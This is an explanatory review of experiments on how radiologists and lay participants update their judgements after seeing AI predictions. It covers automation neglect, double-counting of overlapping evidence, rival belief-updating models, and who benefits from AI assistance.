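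For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results are for two broad findings, airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart or the central part of the chest.

### Three designs and a panel of experts

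The best way to see how radiologists use a prediction is to compare their assessments of the same patient with and without it, but they may remember a patient they have already assessed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in three ways.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 159 | Read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition | Never gives two opinions of one patient |
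| Four sessions | 33 | Read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions | Radiologists may remember patients |
| Second look | 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then again with it | A second look may change the answer by itself |

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients whose X-rays have already worried someone. Agarwal and colleagues therefore scored the radiologists' answers against the judgement of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years' experience, who read every X-ray together with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 0.5. In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues state that "accuracy" means agreement with this standard. "Error" below is the distance between a radiologist's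 probability and the standard, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent.

### What happened to accuracy

The AI was good at ranking patients. It gave a random patient with a finding a higher probability than a random patient without it 85% of the time. On this measure, it outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's own raised the rate to 88%, so each contained information the other lacked.

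When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, from 0.21 without it. But their probabilities came no closer to the experts'. Their average error was 0.226 with neither the AI nor the patient's clinical history. Adding the AI changed this by +0.003 (standard error 0.004), so an improvement of more than about 3% is unlikely. Clinical history reduced error by 4.0%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

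This average combines gains and losses. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 0.2, seeing the prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the experts'. When the AI was uncertain, giving a mid-range probability, seeing the prediction increased radiologists' error and led to more wrong recommendations. Too few patients had AI probabilities above 0.8 to say much about those cases.

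Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the probability the radiologist gave without AI. The AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. I would expect part of this pattern even if the AI were useless.

 

A radiologist who reports 0.02 partly by chance will tend to give a higher number on a second reading, whether or not the AI's prediction is shown. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because that prediction does not change between readings.

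Seeing a prediction shouldn't make a correct reasoner less accurate on average, so the harm from uncertain predictions suggests that radiologists misused them. The measure of error complicates this argument because it can be lower for an overconfident report than for a correct one. If a finding has a 0.4 chance of being present, a report of 0.15 has an expected error of 0.43, while the correct report of 0.4 has an expected error of 0.48. A radiologist who rightly became less sure would therefore appear to do worse. Agarwal and colleagues can answer this objection because they also estimated the error of an ideal reasoner with the same evidence. That error fell with the AI even where the AI's predictions were uncertain.

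### The belief equation

Bayes' rule multiplies odds by a likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and in 1980 the economist David Grether put a weight on each part of that sum to describe how people depart from the rule. Applied to a radiologist with an AI, the equation is

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

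The final odds are those the radiologist reports after seeing the AI's prediction, and their own odds are those they report without it. The AI's likelihood ratio is the strength of its prediction as evidence. The weights $b$ and $d$ describe how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI's prediction and to their own odds, respectively. If both weights are 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct, the equation is Bayes' rule. Automation neglect means that $b$ is smaller than $d$, and automation bias means that $b$ is larger.

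When the AI's prediction overlaps with evidence the radiologist already has, the correct likelihood ratio includes only what the prediction adds. Someone with signal dependence neglect uses the ratio that would be right for a person who had seen no other evidence. The equation therefore separates giving evidence the wrong weight from misjudging how much the prediction adds, whereas a weight on advice would combine the two errors.

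In the model that fitted best, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.87. When evidence from the AI should have led radiologists to multiply the odds by 4, they multiplied them by only about 1.4 ($4^{0.26}$).

Suppose a radiologist believes that a finding is present with probability 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the AI's prediction is evidence of 1 to 4 against it. If the two sources are independent, the correct odds are 9 divided by 4, or 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69. With the estimated weights, and leaving out a constant that the fitted equation also contains, the odds are

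$$9^{0.87} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{0.26} \approx 6.8 \times 0.70 \approx 4.7$$

This is a probability of about 0.83. Part of that modest fall from 0.90 has little to do with the AI, since a $d$ of 0.87 would by itself lower the belief to 0.87.

### How the rival models lost

To fit the equation, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what an ideal reasoner would conclude from a radiologist's opinion and the AI's prediction together. They trained a statistical model to predict the experts' standard from the opinion and the prediction, using data from the two designs in which radiologists read the same patient with and without the AI. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to reduce the effect of chance variation in any one reading.

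They then compared three models of how radiologists treat the AI's prediction. The last column measures how strongly each model's remaining errors correlate with information they should be unrelated to, so lower is better.

| How radiologists treat the prediction | $b$ | $d$ | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent evidence, one finding at a time | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Allowing for overlap, one finding at a time | 0.23 | 0.99 | 29.4 |
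| Allowing for overlap, and using the probabilities of other findings too | 0.49 | 1.02 | 28.4 |

Statistical tests rejected both models that allow for overlap in favour of the one that ignores it (p < 0.001 for both). All three models show automation neglect, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which model is right.

The same error is easier to see in the raw data. When the AI gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities on average than those who did not, whereas the ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own can explain why radiologists moved in the wrong direction, which giving the AI too little weight can't.

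### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of a finding at 1 to 2 and recommends follow-up whenever the odds are better than even. After allowing for overlap, the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6. A radiologist who used the prediction correctly would move to odds of 3 to 1 and recommend follow-up. A radiologist with a $b$ of 0.26 and a $d$ of 1 would multiply the odds by only 1.6, reach 0.8 to 1 and not recommend it. They would miss an improvement but make the same decision as they would have without the AI.

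If the likelihood ratio is 20, the same radiologist multiplies the odds by 2.2 and reaches about 1.1 to 1. The correct reasoner reaches 10 to 1, but both recommend follow-up.

This holds for any numbers. Underweighting makes the change in belief smaller but doesn't reverse it, so the radiologist's belief ends up between the old belief and the correct one. If it crosses the threshold for follow-up, the correct belief must be on the far side of that threshold too. So a correct reasoner would also change every decision that the radiologist changes. Overweighting, however, can push the belief past the correct one and across a threshold that the correct belief never reaches.

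The proof assumes that radiologists give their own evidence its full weight. The estimated weight, 0.87, is slightly lower, and underweighting one's own evidence can lead to the wrong decision in a close case. But this shortfall seems too small to explain the losses from uncertain predictions.

### How ignoring overlap pushes belief the wrong way

About one in seven of the main findings were present by the experts' standard, which is odds of 1 to 6. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray that multiplies these odds by 6, and so puts the probability at 0.5. The AI detects the same shadow, along with a detail the radiologist missed that halves the odds. It therefore predicts odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33. The AI has used everything the radiologist saw, so the radiologist should also put the probability at 0.33.

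To someone who had seen nothing, a prediction of 0.33 would be evidence for the finding, because it is higher than the starting probability of one in seven. It would raise the odds from 1:6 to 1:2, a likelihood ratio of 3. A radiologist who ignores overlap multiplies their own odds by 3, even though those odds already take the shadow into account.

| Response to the AI's 0.33 | Likelihood ratio used | Final belief |
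|---|---|---|
| Combine the evidence correctly | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| Allow for overlap, but with $b$ = 0.26 | 1/2 | 0.46 |
| Ignore overlap | 3 | 0.75 |
| Ignore overlap, with $b$ = 0.26 | 3 | 0.57 |

The radiologist should become less confident that the finding is present, but becomes more confident because they count the shadow twice. Giving the AI too little weight reduces this error, so persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more, without also correcting for the overlap, would make their estimate worse.

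Agarwal and colleagues used the model to sort the radiologists' unaided readings by how the AI's prediction should change them if radiologists ignore overlap. In 24.7% of readings, the model predicts a move in the right direction that doesn't go too far, and the AI reduced the actual error by 0.111. In 21.5%, it predicts a move in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.043. In the remaining 53.8%, it predicts a move in the right direction that may be too large, and the error rose by 0.033. Weighted by each group's share of readings, these changes almost exactly cancel, which is how a good AI could leave average accuracy unchanged.

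The model correctly predicts the direction of all three changes but not their size. It predicts a reduction of only 0.030, while the actual reduction was 0.111. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because this sorting relies on the same unaided readings used as the baseline.

### Who should read which X-ray?

If seeing the AI's prediction helps in some cases and harms in others, a hospital could decide case by case who sees it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for a hospital that runs the AI first and then chooses between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist with the prediction. For each AI prediction, the policy picks the option with the lowest value of

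$$m \times \text{expected decision loss} + \text{cost of the radiologist's time}$$

Here $m$ is the dollar cost of missing a finding, and the decision loss is measured in missed findings. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a miss.

Most cases should go to the AI alone or to the radiologist alone. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction helps radiologists, but the AI alone does even better and costs nothing. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, but they do worse if they see its prediction.

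For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to half, and most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. Unaided radiologists make errors equivalent to 12.4 misses per 100 cases. The most accurate division of work reduces these errors and saves about $5 of radiologist time per case.

If radiologists combined evidence correctly, the policy would instead be to show them the prediction for every case they read, and to let the AI decide alone only when a radiologist was unlikely to change the answer. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone. The case for keeping radiologists and AI apart therefore depends on radiologists' errors, and training that corrected those errors would undermine it.

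*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) offers some further support for choosing case by case. It uses data from the design without repeats and a policy based on both the X-ray and the AI's probability. When radiologists' time was free, this policy reduced average error by 0.025 compared with the best single option for every case. As their time became more expensive, the policy sent every case to the AI.

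Both calculations treat each finding separately, but a radiologist reads a whole X-ray. To follow them, a hospital might have to send two findings in the same patient to different readers. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they receive only those that are difficult for the AI.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, has since argued for this separation in practice. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes his editorial with the physician Eric Topol, which calls for clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists. The article also reports that Rajpurkar expects to reconsider once AI systems can handle the range of tasks that a senior trainee does.

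### How much depends on the experts?

Whether the AI outperformed most radiologists depends heavily on whose assessments are treated as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists' assessments with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% of radiologists if those participants had seen the clinical history, and 48% if they had not. By that standard, the AI was about as accurate as a typical radiologist, so it is less surprising that its predictions didn't help on average.

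The effects on error are more stable, though not entirely stable. The table shows how much each kind of information changed error under different standards, with standard errors of 0.003 or 0.004.

| Standard | Effect of the AI | Effect of clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts, present or absent | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Five experts, average probability | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Other participants, who saw the history | +0.008 | −0.014 |
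| Other participants, who saw only the X-ray | +0.019 | +0.003 |

Under every standard, the AI either made radiologists worse or reduced their error by about 3% at most. The standards set by other participants are probably biased against the AI, because if it corrected a mistake that most radiologists make, the correction would count as an error.

The benefit of clinical history is less certain, because it disappears when the people who set the standard for a correct diagnosis haven't seen the history. The history probably helps radiologists reach the right diagnosis, as the example of the cough suggests, but some of the measured benefit may only be agreement between people who have read the same notes.

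### Repeated readings and an unplanned test

Memory doesn't seem to explain the main result. In the four-session design, radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The design without repeats, where memory can't matter, also showed no average improvement. Memory is a bigger concern for the estimates of $b$ and $d$, because they come entirely from the 68 radiologists who read patients more than once. About half of those radiologists always saw the AI's prediction the second time they read a patient.

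Agarwal and colleagues registered their plans before the experiment, but did not include the test between models of belief. Researchers who choose a test after seeing the data have more freedom to find one that gives a clear answer. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test on a wider set of findings, the results again supported the model that ignores overlap, with a $b$ of 0.18 and a $d$ of 1.05. For the overall judgement of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the test could not distinguish between the three models.

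A further check gives more reason to doubt automation neglect. The radiologists' probabilities for the two main findings averaged 0.23, although the experts judged them present only about 15% of the time. The ideal reasoner corrects for such exaggeration, so some of the apparent failure to use the AI might be a failure to report sensible probabilities. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided probabilities before fitting the equation, $b$ rose to 0.59 and $d$ fell to 0.62.

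With these weights, radiologists responded too weakly to both sources but hardly favoured their own. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the sources still fitted much better than the other two, although none of the three now fitted well. Signal dependence neglect is therefore the better supported of the two errors. How far radiologists undervalue the AI relative to themselves, perhaps through overconfidence, depends on whether we treat their stated probabilities as what they actually believed. None of the three models tested whether radiologists simply move towards the AI's number without treating it as evidence.

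### Which radiologists gained?

The average effect could also be zero because the predictions helped some radiologists and made others less accurate. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, re-analysed data from 140 of the radiologists on 15 findings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's effect on error ranged across radiologists from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited.

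Radiologists' skill also did not reliably predict how much the AI helped them. If researchers use the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, the weakest radiologists appear to gain most. This is mostly because someone who happens to read a set of X-rays badly without the AI will probably do better next time anyway, and that improvement gets counted as an effect of the AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

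The AI's own accuracy mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the experts', it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was wrong by more than 80 points, which was rare, it increased their error by 16.8 points. Predictions that were too low did less harm than predictions that were too high, and moderately low ones even helped. This makes sense if radiologists tend to overestimate probabilities, because a low prediction may offset that tendency. But the AI's errors were not random, and the patients it misjudged may have been unusual in other ways.

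*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) measured how often the probability estimates of all 227 radiologists were on the correct side of 50%. Across the 15 findings, this accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, so whether the AI helped depends slightly on the measure. Many of these findings are rare, so it is easy to be right by saying they are absent.

Martin also found that, among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate gained more from the AI. This effect was modest, at 0.7 percentage points for a typical difference in accuracy between radiologists (one standard deviation). Radiologists whose confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more than others who were equally accurate. That effect was 0.5 percentage points for a typical difference, and it was not statistically significant in the largest of the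 three designs on its own.

### Newer systems

CheXpert is old by the standards of AI, and a better program might produce a different result. Studies of other systems are mixed. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75.4% of readings without AI assistance and 78.3% with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 240 readings the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammograms, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, also found no significant improvement from AI assistance.

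*From Bench to Bedside* (2025) reported a more positive result for an AI that drafts whole reports on chest X-rays. Junior radiologists who edited these drafts produced better reports than colleagues who wrote their own. They could keep what was right in a draft and change what was wrong, whereas a radiologist who sees a prediction of 0.33 has to work out how much of their own evidence is already in that number.

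Radiologists may also change how they use an AI over months of real work, which an experiment of a few sessions can't show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an approved AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. Patients' death rates didn't change, which is reassuring but doesn't show which explanation is right.

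## Do people weigh a recommendation as evidence or just move towards it?

The models that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to radiologists' reports all assume that a person treats the AI's prediction as evidence, even if they misjudge how strong that evidence is. But people might ignore its strength and just move their own belief towards the AI's answer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compared these possibilities in an online experiment. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.

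The 377 participants each saw 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, and reported the probability that each person was over 21. After each report, a pop-up message gave an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could change their answer. They never learned the person's true age. Everyone had a chance of a $6 bonus, which depended on the accuracy of one report picked at random from before or after a recommendation. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of first and final beliefs, excluding 68 rounds in which time ran out.

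The AI was right about 76% of the faces. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of rounds, and their final answers in 66.2%. On average, they did better with the AI than alone, but 91% of them would have done better by copying it every time.

About half of the participants (188) learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, that it used only the photograph, and how reliable each of its two answers was. The other 189 learned nothing about the AI.

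### Large moves and no moves

Participants moved towards the recommendation by 0.070 on average, for example from 0.50 to 0.57, but few of them made a change of that size. They left their belief unchanged in 78.6% of rounds, and when they did change it, the average change was about 0.36.

Whether they moved depended on what they had believed before.

| First belief that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average change |
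|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Over 21 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 or more | Under 21 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 or less | Over 21 | 0.292 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Over 21 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Under 21 | 0.078 |

People who were already confident shifted their judgement very little when the AI agreed with them and a lot when it disagreed. Unsure people shifted theirs much less than confident people whom the AI contradicted.

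Kovach and colleagues also estimated when people stop moving. Average movement fell to zero once the first belief was above 0.620 after the recommendation "Over 21", or below 0.310 after "Under 21".

Participants differed a lot. Thirty-two never changed an answer, and 302 changed some answers but fewer than half. Only 46.7% had clear stopping points of their own for both recommendations. Almost all (99.7%) passed the test for moving further when the AI contradicted them more, but a participant failed only if there was significant evidence of the opposite, so even someone who never moved would pass.

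### Three models of a changed belief

In the first model, the log-odds model from the radiology experiment, a person multiplies their odds by the strength of the evidence but may give either one the wrong weight. Suppose that "More likely Over 21" is evidence of 2 to 1 and that the person weights both correctly. Initial beliefs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 then become 0.18, 0.67 and 0.89. The middle belief changes most in this model, because multiplying the odds has little effect on a probability already close to 0 or 1, but participants showed the opposite pattern.

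In *Learning from a Black Box*, Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022) argue that Bayes' rule requires knowledge that people lack when they don't know how a recommendation is produced. To apply it to a restaurant tip from an app, a person would have to know how likely the app was to recommend the restaurant if they would like it, and how likely if they wouldn't. The most useful recommendations can also be ones that nobody expected. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, many observers thought the move was a mistake and only later came to admire it.

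Their alternative is the contraction rule. The person picks one belief $r$ to represent the recommendation, then moves a fixed share $t$ of the way towards it, depending on how much they trust the source:

$$\text{final belief} = \text{first belief} + t \times (r - \text{first belief})$$

Here $t$ works like a weight on advice, except that the recommendation contains no number, so the person has to supply one.

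The third model is inertial updating, in which a recommendation rules out some beliefs. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025) describes a person who accepts the information and changes their belief as little as possible. They keep their belief if it already fits the information, and otherwise adopt the nearest belief that does.

Dominiak and colleagues use the example of an AI report that 80% of similar patients improved at least partly after a treatment. Suppose a doctor had put the chances of no improvement, partial improvement and complete improvement at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last two now have to add up to 0.8. Under a large family of distance measures, the nearest belief that fits the report keeps partial and complete improvement in the ratio of 3 to 2, so the new probabilities are 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32.

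A person who doesn't fully trust the source moves only part of the way to the nearest belief that fits the recommendation. In the age task, "More likely Over 21" taken literally fits any belief of at least 0.5 that the person is over 21, but someone might read it more strictly, as at least 0.62. The table uses invented numbers to compare the three models after a recommendation of "Over 21".

| First belief | Bayes' rule, evidence of 2 to 1 | Contraction rule, 40% of the way to 0.62 | Inertial updating, 40% of the way to a threshold of 0.62 |
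|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The last two models differ only for the person who starts at 0.8. Under the contraction rule, this person becomes less sure that the face belongs to someone over 21, even though the AI has just agreed with them, whereas under inertial updating they stay at 0.8.

### Which model predicted best?

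Kovach and colleagues fitted each model to 70% of the data and measured its squared error on the other 30%, repeating this with 100 random splits. They did this for the pooled data and then for each participant separately. One version of inertial updating fixed the threshold at 0.5, and a more flexible version estimated a separate threshold for each recommendation.

| Model | Free parameters | Error, all data together | Average error, person by person | Participants it predicted best |
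|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 0.0402 | 0.0256 | 32.1% |
| Contraction rule | 4 | 0.0336 | 0.0159 | 13.0% |
| Inertial, threshold of 0.5 | 1 | 0.0336 | 0.0221 | 22.5% |
| Inertial, estimated thresholds | 3 | 0.0330 | 0.0158 | 32.4% |

On the combined data, the flexible inertial model had the lowest error in all 100 splits. The log-odds model did worst, mainly because it can't produce large moves away from confident beliefs. Among participants who began at 0.1 or below, the average belief rose from 0.025 to 0.318 when the AI answered "Over 21". Starting from 0.025, the fitted log-odds model predicts a rise to only about 0.10, while the flexible inertial model predicts a rise to 0.29.

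The simpler inertial model did nearly as well with a single parameter. This result is informative because the simple model could easily have failed on the real data, whereas a model with several parameters can fit almost anything. Kovach and colleagues checked this by fitting the models to made-up patterns of belief change. The one-parameter model left 57% of the error that would result from predicting no change, while the others left only 2% to 8%.

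The results for individuals are less clear. The log-odds model made the best predictions for about a third of participants, almost as many as the flexible inertial model did. The flexible inertial model and the contraction rule had statistically indistinguishable average errors per person. Every model can make the same prediction for the 32 people who never moved, so their data can't distinguish between the models.

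All of these models describe averages better than single answers. The AI disagreed with participants' first judgement in 37.5% of rounds, but participants changed their answer in only 21.4%, so they must have kept their answer in at least about four in ten of the disagreements. Under inertial updating with a threshold of 0.5, anyone who trusts the AI at all should move at least a little each time it contradicts them. The averages may hide a mixture of strategies, with some people ignoring the AI and others changing their minds almost completely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* also points out this familiar problem with the weight on advice.

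### Could participants have been weighing evidence after all?

We can translate any change of belief into the strength of evidence that would justify it. In the inertial column of the earlier table, the person who moves from 0.1 to 0.31 acts as if the recommendation were evidence of 4 to 1. The person who starts at 0.5 acts as if it were evidence of 1.2 to 1, and the person who stays at 0.8 acts as if it were no evidence at all.

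Overlap could make this reasonable. The AI and the participant looked at the same photograph, so when they agreed, the AI may have noticed only what the participant had already seen. When they disagreed, it may have picked up something the participant had missed. Kovach and colleagues tested a log-odds model that allows for overlap, and its error fell from 0.0402 to 0.0390. This is an improvement, but the contraction rule and both inertial models still did much better. (Among the radiologists, by contrast, the model that ignored overlap fitted best.)

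Bayesian reasoning is hard to rule out entirely. Dominiak and colleagues prove that almost any response to information is consistent with Bayes' rule if we can assume anything about how the person thinks the information is generated. For example, someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.55 might believe that the AI is barely better than guessing. To test whether people follow the rule, researchers therefore need to know what those people believe about the AI.

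Careless first reports could also explain some of the large moves. Suppose 60% of the people who first answered 0.02 meant it, and the other 40% answered in haste and would have said 0.5 if they had looked properly. An answer of "Over 21" was evidence of about 2.75 to 1. If everyone applied Bayes' rule to their true starting belief, the first group would move to 0.05 and the second to 0.73. The average would be about 0.33, close to the real average of 0.318.

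But the people who answered in haste should also correct themselves when the AI answers "Under 21". They would then go from 0.02 to 0.20, away from the recommendation, and participants moved away from the recommendation in fewer than 2% of rounds. Kovach and colleagues also let the log-odds model treat extreme reports as less extreme than they looked, and it still came last on the combined data. It is still possible that people notice a careless answer only when the AI contradicts it, and participants do seem to have spent longer on their final answer in those rounds.

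The large moves were not necessarily a mistake, either. Many people are overconfident in their judgement of faces, so a disagreement is a good reason to reconsider. Kovach and colleagues calculated how much participants would have gained by moving to the answer that Bayes' rule gives if overlap is ignored. The gain was largest when the AI contradicted a confident belief, and close to zero or negative when it confirmed one.

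### Did the strength of the evidence matter?

People who treat recommendations as evidence should respond more to the more reliable ones. The AI was right 80% of the time when it answered "Under 21" and 73% of the time when it answered "Over 21", so "Under 21" was the stronger evidence (odds of 4 to 1, compared with 2.75 to 1). Yet confident participants moved further when the AI contradicted them with "Over 21" (0.292) than with "Under 21" (0.200).

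Participants also misjudged which of the AI's two answers was more reliable. In a survey at the end, those who had received information about the AI estimated that "Over 21" was right 71% of the time and "Under 21" 62%. The wording of that information may explain the mistake. According to the paper's text, the message said that the AI recognised 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21, which could easily suggest that "Over 21" was the safer answer. The paper's screenshot of the message instead shows how often the person was over 21 after each recommendation. Either way, participants may have weighed the evidence sensibly, given a mistaken belief about the AI.

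Learning about the AI made little difference to how people changed their beliefs. The stopping point after "Over 21" was 0.59 for people given the information and 0.64 for the others, and the stopping points after "Under 21" were almost identical. Dominiak and colleagues interpret this to mean that people respond to the content of a recommendation without trying to work out how reliable it is. However, the two groups had similar views of the AI's overall accuracy (68% and 67%), so we would expect them to behave similarly even if they were weighing the evidence. The experiment varied what people knew about the AI but did not vary its reliability.

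Differences between participants suggest that perceived reliability mattered. In the flexible inertial model, when the AI contradicted them, people who rated its accuracy 20 points higher covered about 7 percentage points more of the distance to the threshold. People who were 20 points more confident in their own first answers covered about 6 percentage points less. These are correlations, but *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) experimentally varied people's confidence in their starting belief and found that greater confidence led them to change it too little.

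Kovach and colleagues do not claim to know which mental process causes the pattern. People might adopt the belief closest to their own that fits the recommendation, as the inertial model describes. They might pay attention to the AI only when it surprises them, or they might doubt their first impression when the AI contradicts it. Any of these would lead people to change their beliefs a lot after a contradiction and only a little after agreement.

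Giving people several recommendations in a row could help to distinguish the contraction rule from Bayes' rule. Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and receives "over 21" from one AI and "under 21" from another that is equally good and independent. Under Bayes' rule, the two recommendations cancel out and the person returns to 0.5. Under the contraction rule, with representative beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 and a weight of 0.4, the person ends at 0.45 if "under" comes last and 0.55 if "over" does. Ke and colleagues show that this can make beliefs swing back and forth indefinitely, with the latest recommendation always having too much influence. The age experiment couldn't test this because participants received only one recommendation per face.

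### From verdicts to probabilities

These results are for verdicts, and the models make different predictions when the AI gives a probability. Many beliefs are compatible with "More likely Over 21", so someone who already puts the probability at 0.8 can reasonably feel that the verdict tells them nothing new. If the AI instead predicts 0.7, the only compatible belief is 0.7. Inertial updating then always moves people towards that number and becomes a fixed weight on advice, like the naïve advice weighting in the demand experiments. A radiologist who starts at 0.9 and moves 40% of the way to the AI's 0.7 ends at 0.82, less sure of the finding even though the AI's prediction also favours it.

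Kovach and colleagues looked for the same patterns in the data from Agarwal's radiologists, who did see probabilities. When the AI's probability was above 0.66 or below 0.33, radiologists changed their beliefs more if the AI contradicted an extreme first belief than if their first belief was near the middle, much as people did with the faces. But the evidence is only a graph of averages, and Kovach and colleagues call it suggestive. They didn't test whether inertial updating predicts the radiologists' reports better than the model in which they ignore overlap. Some of the movement may also be chance variation between readings.

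### Who gains from the AI?

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used the age task, with the same 160 photographs, to study which people benefit from an AI's predictions. Of its 732 participants, 239 never had an AI and 493 had one for half of the faces. The AI gave the percentage chance that the person in the photograph was over 21, such as 70%. These 493 participants knew that the AI was calibrated and that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

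The AI raised accuracy from 65.5% to 72.4%, but 68% of the people who had it would have done better by following it every time.

Caplin and colleagues expected the gains to depend on people's ability and on how well they knew it. They measured both on faces that people judged without the AI, and measured the gains on other faces. Ability was the share of answers on the correct side of 50%. To measure how well people knew their ability, they compared each person's average confidence with their accuracy. A person is well calibrated in this sense if the two match. Most people were not, and confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average.

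People with lower ability gained more from the AI, by 2.2 percentage points for a typical difference in ability (one standard deviation). Among people of equal ability, those who knew their own ability better gained more, by 1.4 points for a typical difference in self-knowledge. Someone who is bad at judging ages and knows it can therefore expect to gain nearly 10 points, while someone who is good at it but misjudges their own ability can expect fewer than 3.

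If people decide how much to use an AI by comparing its accuracy with their own, we would expect overconfident people to use it too little. A person who thinks they are right 80% of the time has little reason to listen to an AI that is right 76% of the time. If they are in fact right 60% of the time, they will ignore a lot of good advice.

Caplin and colleagues found some support for this when they separated the faces that the AI got right from those it got wrong. Having the AI raised people's accuracy by 13.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 17.4 points when it was wrong. Less confident people gained more when the AI was right. They also seemed to lose more when it was wrong, but that difference was not statistically significant, partly because the AI was wrong on relatively few faces.

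Caplin and colleagues corrected for random noise in the measurement of ability, which could have made calibration look more important than it is. The correction raised the estimated benefit of good calibration from 1.4 points to 1.8.

People with low ability were also among the worst at judging it, which limited how much the AI could help them catch up. The gap in accuracy between a participant at the 75th percentile and one at the 25th was 5.8 percentage points without the AI and 3.9 with it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap with the AI would have been 2.3 points if everyone had known their own ability exactly. Their simulation assumes that people who learned how good they were would use the AI as well as those who already knew. Other studies have found that training can improve calibration, sometimes in less than an hour, but Caplin and colleagues didn't test whether such training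 helps people use an AI.

The link between calibration and gains from AI is less certain among experts. Martin, who co-authored both age experiments, found it in the radiology data using the same measure, which compares average confidence with average accuracy. But this measure can miss errors that cancel out, such as when a radiologist is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones. When he compared confidence with accuracy separately in ten bands, which would reveal such errors, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

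## Do the same patterns appear in real decisions?

In the age experiment, participants who misjudged a face lost at most a chance of a small bonus. A social worker who misjudges a report of abuse may leave a child in danger, and voters may hold a judge responsible for releasing the wrong person. Many social workers and judges also have years of experience and know things about a case that aren't in any database. Field data show what people do with a prediction under these conditions.

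Courts and agencies record the final decision but rarely what the person believed before seeing the prediction, so researchers usually can't calculate a weight on advice. They also can't tell whether a judge who reads a defendant's criminal record, and then a risk score based on that record, counts the same evidence twice. They can, however, count how often people override the algorithm.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

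To judge an override, we need to know what would have happened without it. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and detains the other 40, while an algorithm would have released all 100. Of the 60 released, 12 fail to return to court. We can't observe how many of the 40 detained defendants would have failed to return, so the algorithm's failure rate could be anything from 12% to 52%. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes we observe.

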